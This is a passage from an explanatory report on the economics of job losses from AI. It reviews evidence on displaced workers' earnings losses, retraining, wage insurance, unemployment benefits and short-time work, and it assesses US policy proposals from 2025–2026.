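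Growth could also pay for compensation. In the middle scenario, GDP in 2030 is $36.3 trillion, about $2.8 trillion more than it would be without AI. If displaced workers had earned an average of $70,000 a year (an invented figure), the 15.4 million worker-years would be worth about $1.1 trillion and the 30.8 million about $2.2 trillion, both less than the GDP gain in 2030 alone.

Displaced workers would not automatically receive that money. In the same scenario, workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 56.1 percent, so about nine-tenths of the $2.8 trillion goes to owners of capital. The economy could gain several times what displaced workers lose while most of those workers still end up poorer.

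### Are the past estimates too low or too high?

The main reason to think estimates for displaced workers are too low is that, in several studies, people displaced from occupations changed by technology lost 65 to 100 percent more than others. Early evidence on AI suggests that some people may lose several jobs in a row, because Goldman found, according to Lichtenberg, that those who lose a job exposed to AI often find their next one in exposed work too. The estimates also leave out any pay that other workers lose through crowding.

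There are also good reasons to think the estimates are too high for AI. Long-tenured workers, many of them in shrinking industries, have had the largest losses, while young graduates have lost much less. Krolikowski's objection to the usual comparison groups matters most for people with short tenure. New kinds of work may also reduce the losses. Edwards cites Goldman's estimate that only 40 percent of today's workers are in occupations that existed 85 years ago. But new jobs don't always go to the people who lost the old ones, as the China shock showed.

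Some sceptics think forecasters exaggerate how many people will be displaced, which is a separate question from how much each one loses. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects checking and supervision to grow as AI takes over the core of many jobs. The writer Richard Hanania argues that managers will keep people they don't strictly need, for example to share the blame when something goes wrong. Such habits could delay layoffs for years, but they protect workers less in a recession, when firms have to cut costs.

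For 11 million lost jobs spread over a decade without a deep slump, a range of about 5 to 20 million worker-years seems reasonable. The bottom of the range assumes that half of the job cuts come through retirement and reduced hiring, and the top allows for the larger losses that have followed technological change. A severe recession could push the total towards 30 million. If most of the alternative occupations disappeared too, these figures would not be a useful guide.

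## Can retraining and job-search help undo the losses?

The range of 5 to 20 million worker-years assumes that displaced workers recover about as well as they did in the past. Better retraining and job-search help could reduce the loss per person. In the more favourable American studies, retraining raised displaced workers' earnings by about 6 to 14 percent, but federal programmes have done worse in randomised trials. Long-tenured workers typically lose 15 to 25 percent of their earnings, so retraining has usually made up only part of the loss. Most displaced workers never receive any retraining.

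### How to tell whether training worked

Suppose a worker normally earns $10,000 a quarter. She earns $6,000 in the quarter when she loses her job and enters training, and $9,000 a quarter afterwards. Comparing her earnings in that quarter with her later earnings makes the gain from training look like $3,000. But if similar workers who lost their jobs and did not train recovered to $8,500, the training added only $500. Economists call the drop in earnings just before training the Ashenfelter dip.

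People who choose training also differ from those who don't. Some are unusually motivated, which makes training look more effective than it is. Others enrol because they have no hope of returning to their old industry, which makes it look less effective.

*Further Education During Unemployment* (Leung and Pei, 2023) reports that recent evaluations of federal training for displaced workers, some of them randomised, found effects ranging from zero to lasting losses. The randomised trials may understate what training can do, because they measure the effect of access to a programme, and people can train without it. In one large trial, 28 percent of trainees in the full-access group had trained without the programme's money.

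### Federal training for workers in AI-exposed jobs

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) studies training under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main American programme for retraining adults. It uses about 108,000 periods of training between 2012 and 2023, out of an initial 1.6 million, because the rest had incomplete records.

Anyone can get job-search help at a public job centre, but a caseworker must approve training. The researchers therefore matched each trainee to someone who had received only job-search help. Both had left the programme in the same year and came from the same broad group of occupations, with similar exposure to AI. The researchers also matched them as closely as possible on age, sex, education and location.

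| Trainees | Extra earnings per quarter, compared with their matches |
|---|---|
| From less exposed occupations | About $1,960 |
| From more exposed occupations | $1,470 |
| Aiming for an AI-intensive occupation | $1,040 |

Trainees from exposed occupations earned about 14 percent more than the workers they were matched with. This gain was 25 percent smaller than the gain for trainees from less exposed occupations. Trainees who aimed for AI-intensive work gained 29 percent less than the average trainee from an exposed occupation. Hyman and colleagues conclude that exposed workers mostly adjust by avoiding AI rather than by learning skills that complement it.

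The label "AI-intensive" is slightly misleading, though, because someone who aimed for such a job was not necessarily learning to use AI. An occupation counts as AI-intensive if it scored above the median on a 2017 rating of how well machine learning could do its tasks. Cashiers and office clerks score high on this rating.

The same problem affects the study's most hopeful finding, that 25 to 40 percent of occupations are "AI retrainable". An occupation counts as retrainable if people who left it and trained moved, on average, into work that was better paid and more exposed to AI than the work their matches found. This shows that training can lead to better pay in exposed occupations, but not that those jobs will last, since AI might later take over the same tasks.

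Hyman and colleagues argue that caseworkers' decisions made entry to training partly random. But if caseworkers approved the people most likely to succeed, training would look more effective than it was. Trainees and their matches had similar earnings before training, even though the researchers had not matched them on earnings, so a large error is less likely. The study also covers only people who had earnings in every quarter observed, though including the others barely changed the results. It follows people for only three quarters after training.

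### Training pays more when employers are short of staff

Most of the gains in this study came from the years when employers struggled to fill jobs. A revised version, also called *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, extends the data to 2024. Gains for trainees from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24, mainly because trainees moved into less exposed occupations.

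Hyman and colleagues suggest that an employer with few applicants considers people it would normally reject, and that a training certificate then helps it choose among them. If so, the 14 percent gain is a poor guide to what would happen if AI put many clerks out of work during a slump. The difference in job markets may also partly explain why earlier trials found so little benefit.

A slump can still be a good time to start a course. Leung and Pei found larger gains among people in Ohio who enrolled during the Great Recession and looked for work as hiring recovered. Students also give up less pay when jobs are scarce. The gains seem to depend on the job market at the end of the course, so a recovery would help less if AI had permanently reduced hiring in the occupation they trained for.

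### At community college, the subject matters

More unemployed Americans retrain at public colleges than through federal programmes. In Leung and Pei's Ohio records, nearly 88,000 people enrolled in public colleges and technical centres after a layoff, and 27,000 trained through the federal programme.

In *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2005) examined 65,000 people in Washington State who lost their jobs between 1990 and 1994. About 15 percent completed at least one community college course, earning an average of 0.6 academic years of credits. The researchers estimated that a full year of credits raised later earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women.

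Those averages combine courses with very different effects. A year of quantitative courses, whether vocational or academic, raised men's earnings by about 14 percent and women's by 29 percent. There was little evidence that other courses helped, yet they made up about half of the credits men completed and nearly two-thirds of those women completed.

Suppose the insurance clerk, whose pay fell from $30 an hour to $24, took a year of courses. The average gain for women would raise her pay to about $27. The gain from quantitative courses would raise it to about $31, slightly more than she earned in her old job, though that job might have brought raises by then. The women who chose those courses may also have been unusually good at them, so she could not count on the same result.

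A year of college cost about $8,000, of which students paid around $1,500 and taxpayers the rest. Students also gave up some earnings. Counting all these costs, Jacobson and colleagues estimate that society got back $2.04 for each dollar spent on men under 35 and $1.34 for each dollar spent on older men, who had fewer working years left. They warn that expanding the subsidies might bring smaller gains, because the people who benefit most are probably already enrolling.

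These estimates depend on how well researchers adjust for differences between people. In *How important are fixed effects and time trends in estimating returns*, Dynarski, Jacob and Kreisman (2018) applied the method to about 31,000 community college students in Michigan, most of whom had not been displaced. Adjusting for each person's usual earnings and earnings trend lowered the estimated gain from a certificate from about $2,400 a quarter to $800, and raised the estimated gain from a two-year degree from about $1,900 to $2,300.

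In Ohio, people who enrolled earned less than similar non-enrollees for two years, then about 6 percent more in the third and fourth years. Leung and Pei could follow an early group for longer, and its gain reached 13 percent after ten years. The gain came mainly from people who switched industries, especially into healthcare.

### What it would cost to make up the whole loss

Jacobson and colleagues also calculate how much training a full recovery would take. Suppose a worker's pay falls from $30,000 a year to $25,000. Ordinary education yields about 7 percent a year on what people invest in it, so

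investment needed = yearly loss / rate of return = $5,000 / 0.07 ≈ $71,000

That would pay for about 20 months of full-time training, with some $30,000 for the training itself and $40,000 for the earnings the worker gives up.

American programmes spend far less. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) reports that about 200,000 people a year receive federal training vouchers, at a total cost of $500 million, or $2,500 each. Training at that price can be worth the money without undoing most of a worker's losses.

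### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The longest-running American program for retraining displaced workers was Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered free training and longer unemployment benefits to people who lost their jobs because of imports. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) measured its effects by using differences among the Labor Department investigators who reviewed applications from groups of workers. Some investigators approved many more applications than others, so two similar groups could get different decisions by luck.

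Hyman used records on about 300,000 workers to compare groups with lenient investigators to groups with strict ones. Workers who retrained gave up about $10,000 in earnings while training. After ten years, they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who did not retrain. A third of this gain came from higher wages and the rest from more time in work.

By the tenth year, however, the two groups were earning the same. The gains faded only in states where training was short, and Hyman suggests that short courses taught skills that were in demand at the time but soon went out of date. The programme cost about $10,000 a year for up to two years of training, plus $15,000 a year in benefits. He estimates its yearly return at zero to 9 percent and thinks the true figure is probably higher.

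An official evaluation in 2012 found a much worse result, a net cost to society of about $54,000 per participant (Leibenluft, 2026, *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*). But the evaluation followed people for only four years, and many finished training during the Great Recession. It also compared participants with unemployed people who had not taken part, and the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not observe. Hyman's study is better evidence on whether the training worked.

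The programme's bigger failure was reaching so few people. While competition from China was eliminating up to 2 million jobs, the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. It approved no applications in its first six years, partly because workers had to show that trade agreements were the main cause of their job loss. Congress let it lapse in 2022.

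A similar programme for AI would have even more trouble, because it is hard to prove that AI caused a particular layoff. Leibenluft suggests offering most help to all displaced workers, whatever caused their job loss, which would avoid this problem.

### Training tied to employers

Randomised trials have found much better results for programmes that prepare people for jobs in one industry and work closely with its employers. The economist Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed several of these trials and found lasting earnings gains of 12 to 34 percent. Participants found work more often and also got into better-paid occupations and industries.

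These programmes screen applicants and mainly serve low-wage workers. In the trials, training helped people who passed the screening, but a long-tenured office worker starting from a higher wage might gain less.

Jacobs and Canedy also found the best results in employer-led training, especially apprenticeships, in 23 million records from the federal programme. This was not a randomised trial, so apprentices may have been stronger candidates to begin with. Apprenticeships made up only 2 percent of the programme's training in 2023–24. About 5 percent of all participants received any retraining, and 45 percent returned to their old industry. The programme therefore did little to move people out of jobs at risk from automation, even if training helped the few who got it.

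### Moving ahead in the queue

Job-search help is much cheaper than retraining. Jacobson and colleagues cite a review of early American trials in which job-search help worked about as well as retraining on average. When it works, it raises earnings by about 3 to 5 percent in the short term. But results vary by place: one trial found a gain of about 10 percent in Washington, DC, and none from a similar programme in Florida.

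Even a well-run trial can exaggerate the benefit to the economy, because one person's new job may be a job that someone else would have got. Suppose two towns each have 100 job seekers and 50 vacancies. In the first town, nobody gets help and half of the job seekers find work. In the second, 50 people get coaching and 30 of them find work, compared with 20 of the 50 without coaching. Researchers running a trial in the second town would conclude that coaching raised the chance of finding work from 40 to 60 percent. But 50 people found work in each town, because the extra jobs that went to coached job seekers would otherwise have gone to the others.

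In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) designed a French experiment to detect whether job seekers who get help push others aside, which is what "displacement" means in their title. They randomly chose what share of young, educated job seekers to help in each of 235 local labour markets (none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all), and then which individuals got the help. This let them compare job seekers without help in markets where many others got it with job seekers in markets where nobody did.

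After eight months, the young people assigned to the programme were more likely to have a stable job. The advantage did not last, and part of it came from their taking jobs that people who got no help would otherwise have got, particularly where jobs were scarce. Crépon and colleagues conclude that the programme had very little net benefit.

The result may not hold for older workers or for programmes that teach skills. A course that trains a clerk as a nurse can fill a vacancy that would otherwise stay open. But studies that compare trainees with other job seekers, including the one by Hyman and colleagues, would not measure any harm to people who lose out on a job to a trainee. If AI displaced many people at once, search help without training could mostly affect who gets the remaining jobs. It could still be worthwhile if it gave the people with the most to lose a better chance at those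 jobs.

### Why Danes and Swedes lose less

Some countries limit the losses far better than others. Bertheau and colleagues compared seven countries and found that five years after a mass layoff, displaced workers' earnings were about 10 percent lower in Denmark and Sweden and about 30 percent lower in Italy, Spain and Portugal. Much of the difference arose because more of the displaced workers in southern Europe were out of work at that point, about 20 percent compared with 5 percent in Denmark and Sweden.

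Differences in workers' ages, job tenure and employers explained little of the gap between countries. Spending on active labour market policies (job-search help, training and hiring subsidies) predicted it much better. When these policies' share of a country's labour market spending was 10 percentage points higher, earnings losses three years after a layoff were about 5 percentage points smaller. Training spending accounted for most of this link. The link also appeared within countries over time, so it does not just reflect permanent differences between north and south.

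This is still a correlation, and Bertheau and colleagues call their evidence descriptive. In a slump, governments spend more on unemployment benefits, so the share left for training can fall just when losing a job costs the most. Bertheau and colleagues adjusted for unemployment and got similar results when they measured spending against GDP, which weakens this explanation. But governments that expand training may change other things at the same time, and seven countries are too few to separate every possible cause.

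The American results also suggest that training cannot fully explain why displaced workers lose less in Denmark and Sweden than in southern Europe. If half of the displaced workers in southern Europe took courses that raised their earnings by 10 percent, the average loss there would shrink by less than 4 percentage points, but the gap is 20 points.

### What to train for when other jobs are changing too

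Retraining takes time to pay for itself, and AI may not leave enough of it. Jacobson and colleagues calculate the net gain from a course as

net gain = δ × (1 − 1/(1 + r)ᴺ) / r − C

where δ is the yearly increase in earnings, N is the number of years it lasts, r is the discount rate and C is the cost, including lost pay. Suppose a course costs $10,000 and raises earnings by $2,000 a year, and the discount rate is 2 percent. A 30-year-old who works for another 35 years comes out $40,000 ahead. A 50-year-old who works for another 15 years gains $15,700, one reason why retraining suits older workers less well even though they tend to lose more. If AI made the new skill worthless after five years, both would lose about $600.

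Past results are an uncertain guide to which skills will stay valuable. Quantitative courses raised earnings the most in the 1990s, but programmers and financial analysts are now exposed to AI. Choosing less routine work isn't reliably safer, because, as Jacobs and Canedy point out, it can increase a worker's exposure to AI.

The evidence so far favours moving into work less exposed to AI, and healthcare has been the most common successful destination. But healthcare jobs vary widely, and Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40 percent of federal trainees end up in low-paid support jobs, such as nursing assistant, with little room to advance. Pay in these jobs could also fall if many displaced clerks trained for them at once.

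For the insurance clerk, a short course that an employer has helped design and that leads to a job is probably safer than two years of study for an occupation that looks promising today. She would give up less pay and find out sooner whether the job exists. The risk is that the benefits fade, as Hyman found they did within ten years for short training in the trade programme. She would then need to retrain again, with fewer working years left to recover the cost.

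## Do wage insurance, unemployment benefits and shorter hours limit the losses?

Besides retraining displaced workers, governments can top up their pay if they take a lower-paid job (wage insurance), support them while they search, or pay employers to cut hours instead of staff. Wage insurance has the most encouraging results. An American programme got older displaced workers back into jobs about three months sooner and seems to have saved the government money. But its payments stopped after two years, and displaced workers often earn less for much longer than that.

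### How wage insurance works

Wage insurance replaces part of the gap between old and new pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. In the American programme,

yearly payment = ½ × (old yearly pay − new yearly pay)

for up to two years. At $30 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, the insurance clerk earned $60,000. At $24 an hour she earns $48,000. Half of the $12,000 gap is $6,000 a year, or $12,000 over two years. Congress capped the total at $10,000, so she would get $10,000, provided she was at least 50.

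The payment also changes which jobs are worth taking. Suppose she has an offer at $26 an hour and thinks she could get $28 if she waited. The extra $2 would normally be worth $4,000 a year, but with wage insurance it is worth only $2,000 a year at first, because the higher wage would reduce her payment by $2,000. She has less reason to wait, so she is likely to return to work sooner. The risk is that she settles for a worse job and is still in it when the payments end.

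### Comparing workers just above and below 50

The American programme was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance. Approved workers aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance instead of the usual training and longer unemployment benefits.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares workers who lost their jobs just above and just below the minimum age for wage insurance. Someone displaced at 51 is much like someone displaced at 49, except that only the older one qualifies. Comparing people who received the payments with people who did not would be misleading, because everyone who received them had found a new job. The study covered 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms.

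But American disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To remove this effect, the researchers made the same comparison among workers whose applications for trade assistance had failed. These workers faced the same disability rules but could not get wage insurance at any age. The invented figures below show the calculation.

| Share with a job | Just under 50 | Just over 50 | Difference |
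|---|---|---|---|
| Application approved | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| Application denied | 50% | 47% | −3 points |

The estimated effect is 10 − (−3) = 13 percentage points.

In the real data, eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the difference faded to zero after four years. By then, eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more in total, not counting the payments. This is a large gain compared with the $68,630 that workers just too young to qualify earned on average over the same four years.

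Almost all of the gain came from eligible workers returning to work sooner, as their first spell without a job was about three months shorter. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that they accepted lower wages, which was the main worry about the policy. But they were no more likely to change industry or join a better employer, so the programme did not move people into growing lines of work, which some supporters had hoped it would do.

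The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of wage insurance in the early years, because workers under 50 had to train to get the full trade benefits and were not earning while they did. A simulation that varied the generosity of the alternative gave similar results, which is reassuring but depends on the model. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), a smaller study of Virginia, suggests that wage insurance and training may have similar effects in the long run. If so, the advantage of wage insurance would be a faster return to work rather than a better career.

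### How a subsidy can pay for itself

Hyman and colleagues calculate that the programme had a negative net cost, because the government saved on unemployment benefits and collected more tax. This is possible because eligibility changes how people search even if they never claim. Suppose 100 workers are eligible and 30 of them collect $7,000 each, which costs $210,000. If the 100 workers earn an average of $18,000 more and pay 15 percent of it in tax, the government receives $270,000. (The number of claimants, the payment and the tax rate are invented.)

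The calculation assumes that eligible workers don't take jobs from other people, which is reasonable for a small programme but not for one covering millions. If many displaced clerks accepted receptionist jobs sooner, other applicants would wait longer for work, as happened with the French job-search coaching. The effects were no different in places with high unemployment, but the study measured only how the eligible workers fared, so it can't show whether other applicants lost out.

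Eligibility rules can also limit how many people a programme helps. Canada offered a random sample of displaced workers in five cities 75 percent of their lost pay for two years, but only if they found full-time work within 26 weeks. Few did, and the effects were modest. Germany's version required people to apply before starting a new job. Few took part, and the estimates of its effects were too imprecise to be useful.

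The American programme's pay limit also matters for workers displaced by AI. It excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000 a year, so an analyst whose pay fell from $120,000 to $80,000 would have received nothing. The payments were also small compared with the losses. Davis and von Wachter found an average total loss of 1.4 years of earnings for workers displaced in good job markets. If the clerk lost that much, she would lose $84,000, and the maximum payment of $10,000 would cover about 12 percent of it.

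### What unemployment benefits protect

Wage insurance doesn't help people who don't find a new job. They depend on unemployment benefits, which in the United States replace less than 40 percent of wages on average, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a research group that campaigns for more generous benefits. At 40 percent, the clerk would get $480 a week.

Benefits protect her spending and can also help her find a better job. Suppose she could start as a receptionist at $960 a week, or wait four more weeks and find another clerk's job at $1,200. Waiting costs her $1,920, the difference between the receptionist's pay and her benefits over those four weeks. The clerk's higher pay makes up for that in eight weeks. Without benefits, waiting would cost $3,840, and she might be unable to pay her rent.

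The drawback of unemployment benefits is that they reduce the pressure to find work, so some people take longer. Part of this delay comes from people who could not otherwise afford to keep looking, though economists have often treated all of it as waste. Raj Chetty estimated that this part accounts for about 60 percent of the effect of American benefits on the length of unemployment.

In Germany, Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender found that each extra month of benefits kept people out of work for only three or four days longer. Longer benefits could raise later pay by giving people more time to find a good match, or lower it by keeping them out of work longer. In the German study of workers who qualified for longer benefits at certain birthdays, the extra time out of work lowered wages slightly. In Austria, by contrast, Arash Nekoei and Andrea Weber found that nine more weeks of benefits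 raised pay in the next job by about 0.5 percent and kept people out of work for only about two days longer.

Both effects on pay are tiny compared with losses of 15 to 25 percent, so the length of benefits probably does little to worsen or reduce the lasting damage. The stronger argument for benefits is that they keep people solvent.

### Why the balance shifts in a slump

When jobs are scarce, one person's slower search leaves a vacancy for somebody else. An Austrian programme that began in 1988 gave workers over 50 in certain regions up to four years of unemployment benefits. Rafael Lalive, Camille Landais and Josef Zweimüller found that these workers stayed unemployed much longer, but people in the same regions who did not qualify found jobs faster. A study of the recipients alone would have overstated the programme's cost to the economy.

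American experience in the pandemic also suggests that generous benefits do little harm when hiring is weak. Research at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, cited in a Newsday opinion piece, found that even an extra $600 a week did not discourage people from taking jobs. One reason is that the supplement was temporary, while a job might last for years.

A slump therefore strengthens the case for longer benefits, but extra time to search is less useful when the fall in demand for an occupation is lasting. If AI has replaced claims clerks everywhere, more time to look for a clerk's job helps little. A clerk may do better to start something else early, though she still needs money to live on while she does.

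Many people affected by AI would get no benefits. Equitable Growth points out that the American system leaves out millions of entry-level, part-time, self-employed and gig workers. That is a serious gap if employers respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners.

### Cutting hours instead of jobs

Suppose an insurer with 100 clerks has 20 percent less work. It could lay off 20 people, or cut everyone's week from 40 hours to 32. Under a short-time work scheme, the government pays part of the lost wages. If that part is 80 percent, a clerk who earned $1,200 a week loses $240, gets back $192 and ends up with $1,152. She also keeps her seniority, her match with the employer and any wage premium, which displaced workers find hardest to recover.

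Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais studied such a scheme in Italy during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. In some industries, only firms with more than 15 employees qualified, so the researchers could compare firms on either side of that limit. While firms received the subsidy, hours per worker fell by about 40 percent, and the number of employees was higher than it would otherwise have been by a similar proportion.

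Most of the benefit disappeared after short-time work ended. Less productive firms had been the most likely to use the scheme, and when the downturn persisted, many could not keep their workers without it. By holding on to workers, they had also slowed hiring at more productive firms nearby. Giupponi and Landais conclude that short-time work is valuable in a temporary downturn but much less so in a lasting one.

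This makes subsidies for shorter hours less useful against job losses from AI. If software now does the clerks' work, the hours won't come back when the economy recovers. A subsidy could still spread a small cut over time. Suppose the insurer permanently needs 10 percent fewer clerk hours and 2.5 percent of its clerks retire each year. It could shorten everyone's week at first and lengthen it again as people retire, and after four years it would have the right number of full-time clerks without laying anyone off. If it needed 30 percent fewer hours, this would take 12 years. Few governments would subsidize unneeded jobs for that long, and a clerk in her thirties would spend those years in an occupation with little future.

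Shorter hours would make more sense if people used the free time to train. They are also more useful when AI layoffs happen during a recession, because nobody can tell then which jobs are gone for good and which will return.

### Notice and severance pay

American law requires employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. Notice lets people search while they still have a job, and a Swedish study by Jonas Cederlöf and colleagues found that workers entitled to longer notice had smaller earnings losses. But notice helps only if people can act on it. Australia's car workers had about three years' warning, but those whose skills were hard to use elsewhere still lost a great deal.

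Like the mass-layoff studies, the American rule would also miss many AI layoffs, because a company that removes a few positions at a time does not have to announce them. Leibenluft proposes giving firms more reason to warn workers early and opening public services to people in threatened occupations before they lose their jobs.

Severance pay is a lump sum from the employer, often one or two weeks' pay for each year of service. At that rate, the clerk would get $12,000 to $24,000 after ten years. Because she keeps the money whatever she does next, it gives her no direct reason to delay taking a job, although the savings may let her search for longer.

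Employers set severance before anyone knows how much each worker will lose, so someone who finds a job at the same pay within a week gets the same amount as a colleague who never works again. If a few people with catastrophic losses account for much of the average loss, as Hanushek and colleagues found, severance pays many people who need little help and gives far too little to those who need the most. Wage insurance matches the actual loss more closely, but only for people who find work.

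In the 1960s, several unions negotiated broader help for workers whose jobs were disappearing, in the form of automation funds agreed with employers. The fund at Armour, a meatpacking company, tried retraining workers and helping them move, and its managers changed their approach when early efforts went badly. Leibenluft writes that such funds reduced the harm but did not fully undo it. Few private-sector office workers in the United States have a union that could bargain for one.

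### Which tool fits which loss

The same pay cut can have several causes, and each tool deals with only some of them.

| Why the loss lasts | Most suitable help | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The new employer pays less, or the job is a worse match | Wage insurance | Lower pay after the payments end |
| The worker's skills have lost value | Training, with an income during the course | The risk that the new skills also lose value |
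| Finding work takes too long | Notice, job-search help, wage insurance | People for whom no suitable job exists |
| Health suffers | Steady income and health insurance | Harm from lost status or purpose |

The case for giving displaced workers more than cash is clearest when AI makes their skills obsolete. Braxton and Taska suggest that the best support for unemployed people may include encouragement to retrain. Leibenluft thinks wage insurance is a better choice than retraining for workers near retirement, who have little time to recover the cost of a course.

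The evidence is weakest for the row on health. Replacing income might prevent some of the extra deaths among displaced men, but lost income explained much less of the increase in deaths in Finland than it seemed to in Pennsylvania. None of the wage insurance results cover health. In the United States, losing a job can also mean losing health insurance, and from 2002 trade assistance included a tax credit towards the cost of insurance.

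### Should workers have to prove that AI took their job?

Workers displaced from occupations that technology has changed lose more than other displaced workers, which is an argument for giving them extra help. But under trade assistance, requiring officials to first establish why workers lost their jobs has caused problems.

According to Leibenluft, approval depended heavily on who was judging the applications. Officials approved 81 percent in 1980 but fewer than 15 percent in 1981 and 1982, after the Reagan administration took a harder line. Even successful applicants often waited months or years for help, long after they needed it most. He argues that officials put more effort into screening out ineligible workers than into making sure eligible ones got help.

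Proving that AI caused a job loss would be harder still. Imports leave customs records, but an insurer that buys new software, loses a contract and cuts 50 clerks in the same year may not know whether the software or the lost contract caused the cuts. An AI-only scheme could also be unfair, because a well-paid analyst replaced by software could get far more help than a shop worker whose employer went bankrupt.

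The main argument for a programme specific to AI is political. Yotam Margalit, whose research Leibenluft cites, found that American voters punished the governing party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was stronger where officials had denied many applications for assistance. A visible programme for AI might reduce a similar backlash. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends exploring an assistance programme for automation that could grow with the number of people displaced. The Economic Policy Institute, in *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, wants to reduce the harm of losing a job for any reason.

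Leibenluft's compromise seems the most practical. Everyone who loses a job would get better basic support, and people from certain high-risk occupations would qualify for more without having to prove anything. This fits Braxton and Taska's research, which found larger losses among people who lost jobs in fast-changing occupations for any reason. A clerk whose employer went bankrupt faces the same shrunken job market as one replaced by software. The drawbacks are that some people would get extra help they did not need, and officials would have to keep the list of occupations up to date.

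### Proposals as of late 2026

The largest of the many plans put forward by members of Congress concern unemployment benefits. On 23 October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. According to the committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), the bill would set national minimum standards for benefits, cover more types of worker and create an allowance for job seekers who are still not covered, including gig workers.

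Under the bill, benefits could also last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, compared with a usual maximum of 26 weeks now, as Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. A separate programme, Transition Wages, would pay people displaced by technology for up to 26 additional weeks while they retrain. Despite its name, it is not wage insurance, which tops up people's pay when they take a lower-paid job.

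The 8.5 percent trigger suits a deep recession better than a steady wave of AI layoffs. In the middle scenario from Korinek and colleagues, unemployment rises only to 4.6 percent, so millions of people could be displaced without the full extension starting. Transition Wages would also again require proof of what caused each job loss. Other critics will object to the cost, or expect longer benefits to lengthen unemployment, though the evidence suggests this effect is small in a slump.

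The committee's announcement describes the text as draft legislation, but CBS News reported in *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) that Wyden had introduced it. Blake thinks the proposal is unlikely to get through a committee that Republicans control. The proposal builds on Wyden's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which went to the same committee in July 2025.

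Two other Democratic bills would tax the AI industry to help workers. Senator Mark Kelly's would tax large technology companies to fund training, a stronger safety net and paid work that leads to a qualification, according to supporters' statements in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026). In the House, Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced a bill in August to counter mass unemployment caused by AI. It would tax tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and spend the money on jobs in construction, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). A token tax falls equally on software that replaces workers and software that helps them, so it could discourage both.

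In November 2025, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require large employers to report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department. The reports would provide useful data, since the Displaced Worker Survey does not list automation as a reason for losing a job. But they would rely on employers to say whether AI caused a layoff, as today's counts of AI layoffs do. New York State added a question about automation to its layoff notices in March 2025, and no employer answered yes in the first few months.

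Plans for wage insurance come mostly from think tanks. *AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026), a memo from the centre-left group Third Way, proposes a federal programme alongside benefits that expand automatically in a downturn. Robert Litan, an economist who argued for wage insurance in the 1980s, set out a costed scheme in autumn 2026 in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. The American results support trying wage insurance on a larger scale, but they come from people aged about 50, so a plan for workers of all ages would be largely untested.

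In November, Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argued that uncertainty about how fast AI will displace workers does not justify waiting. This argument is persuasive for aid to all displaced workers, because people lose jobs for other reasons every month and the money would do some good even if AI displaced hardly anyone. It is less persuasive for programs triggered only by AI layoffs, because their value depends on forecasts that still disagree widely.
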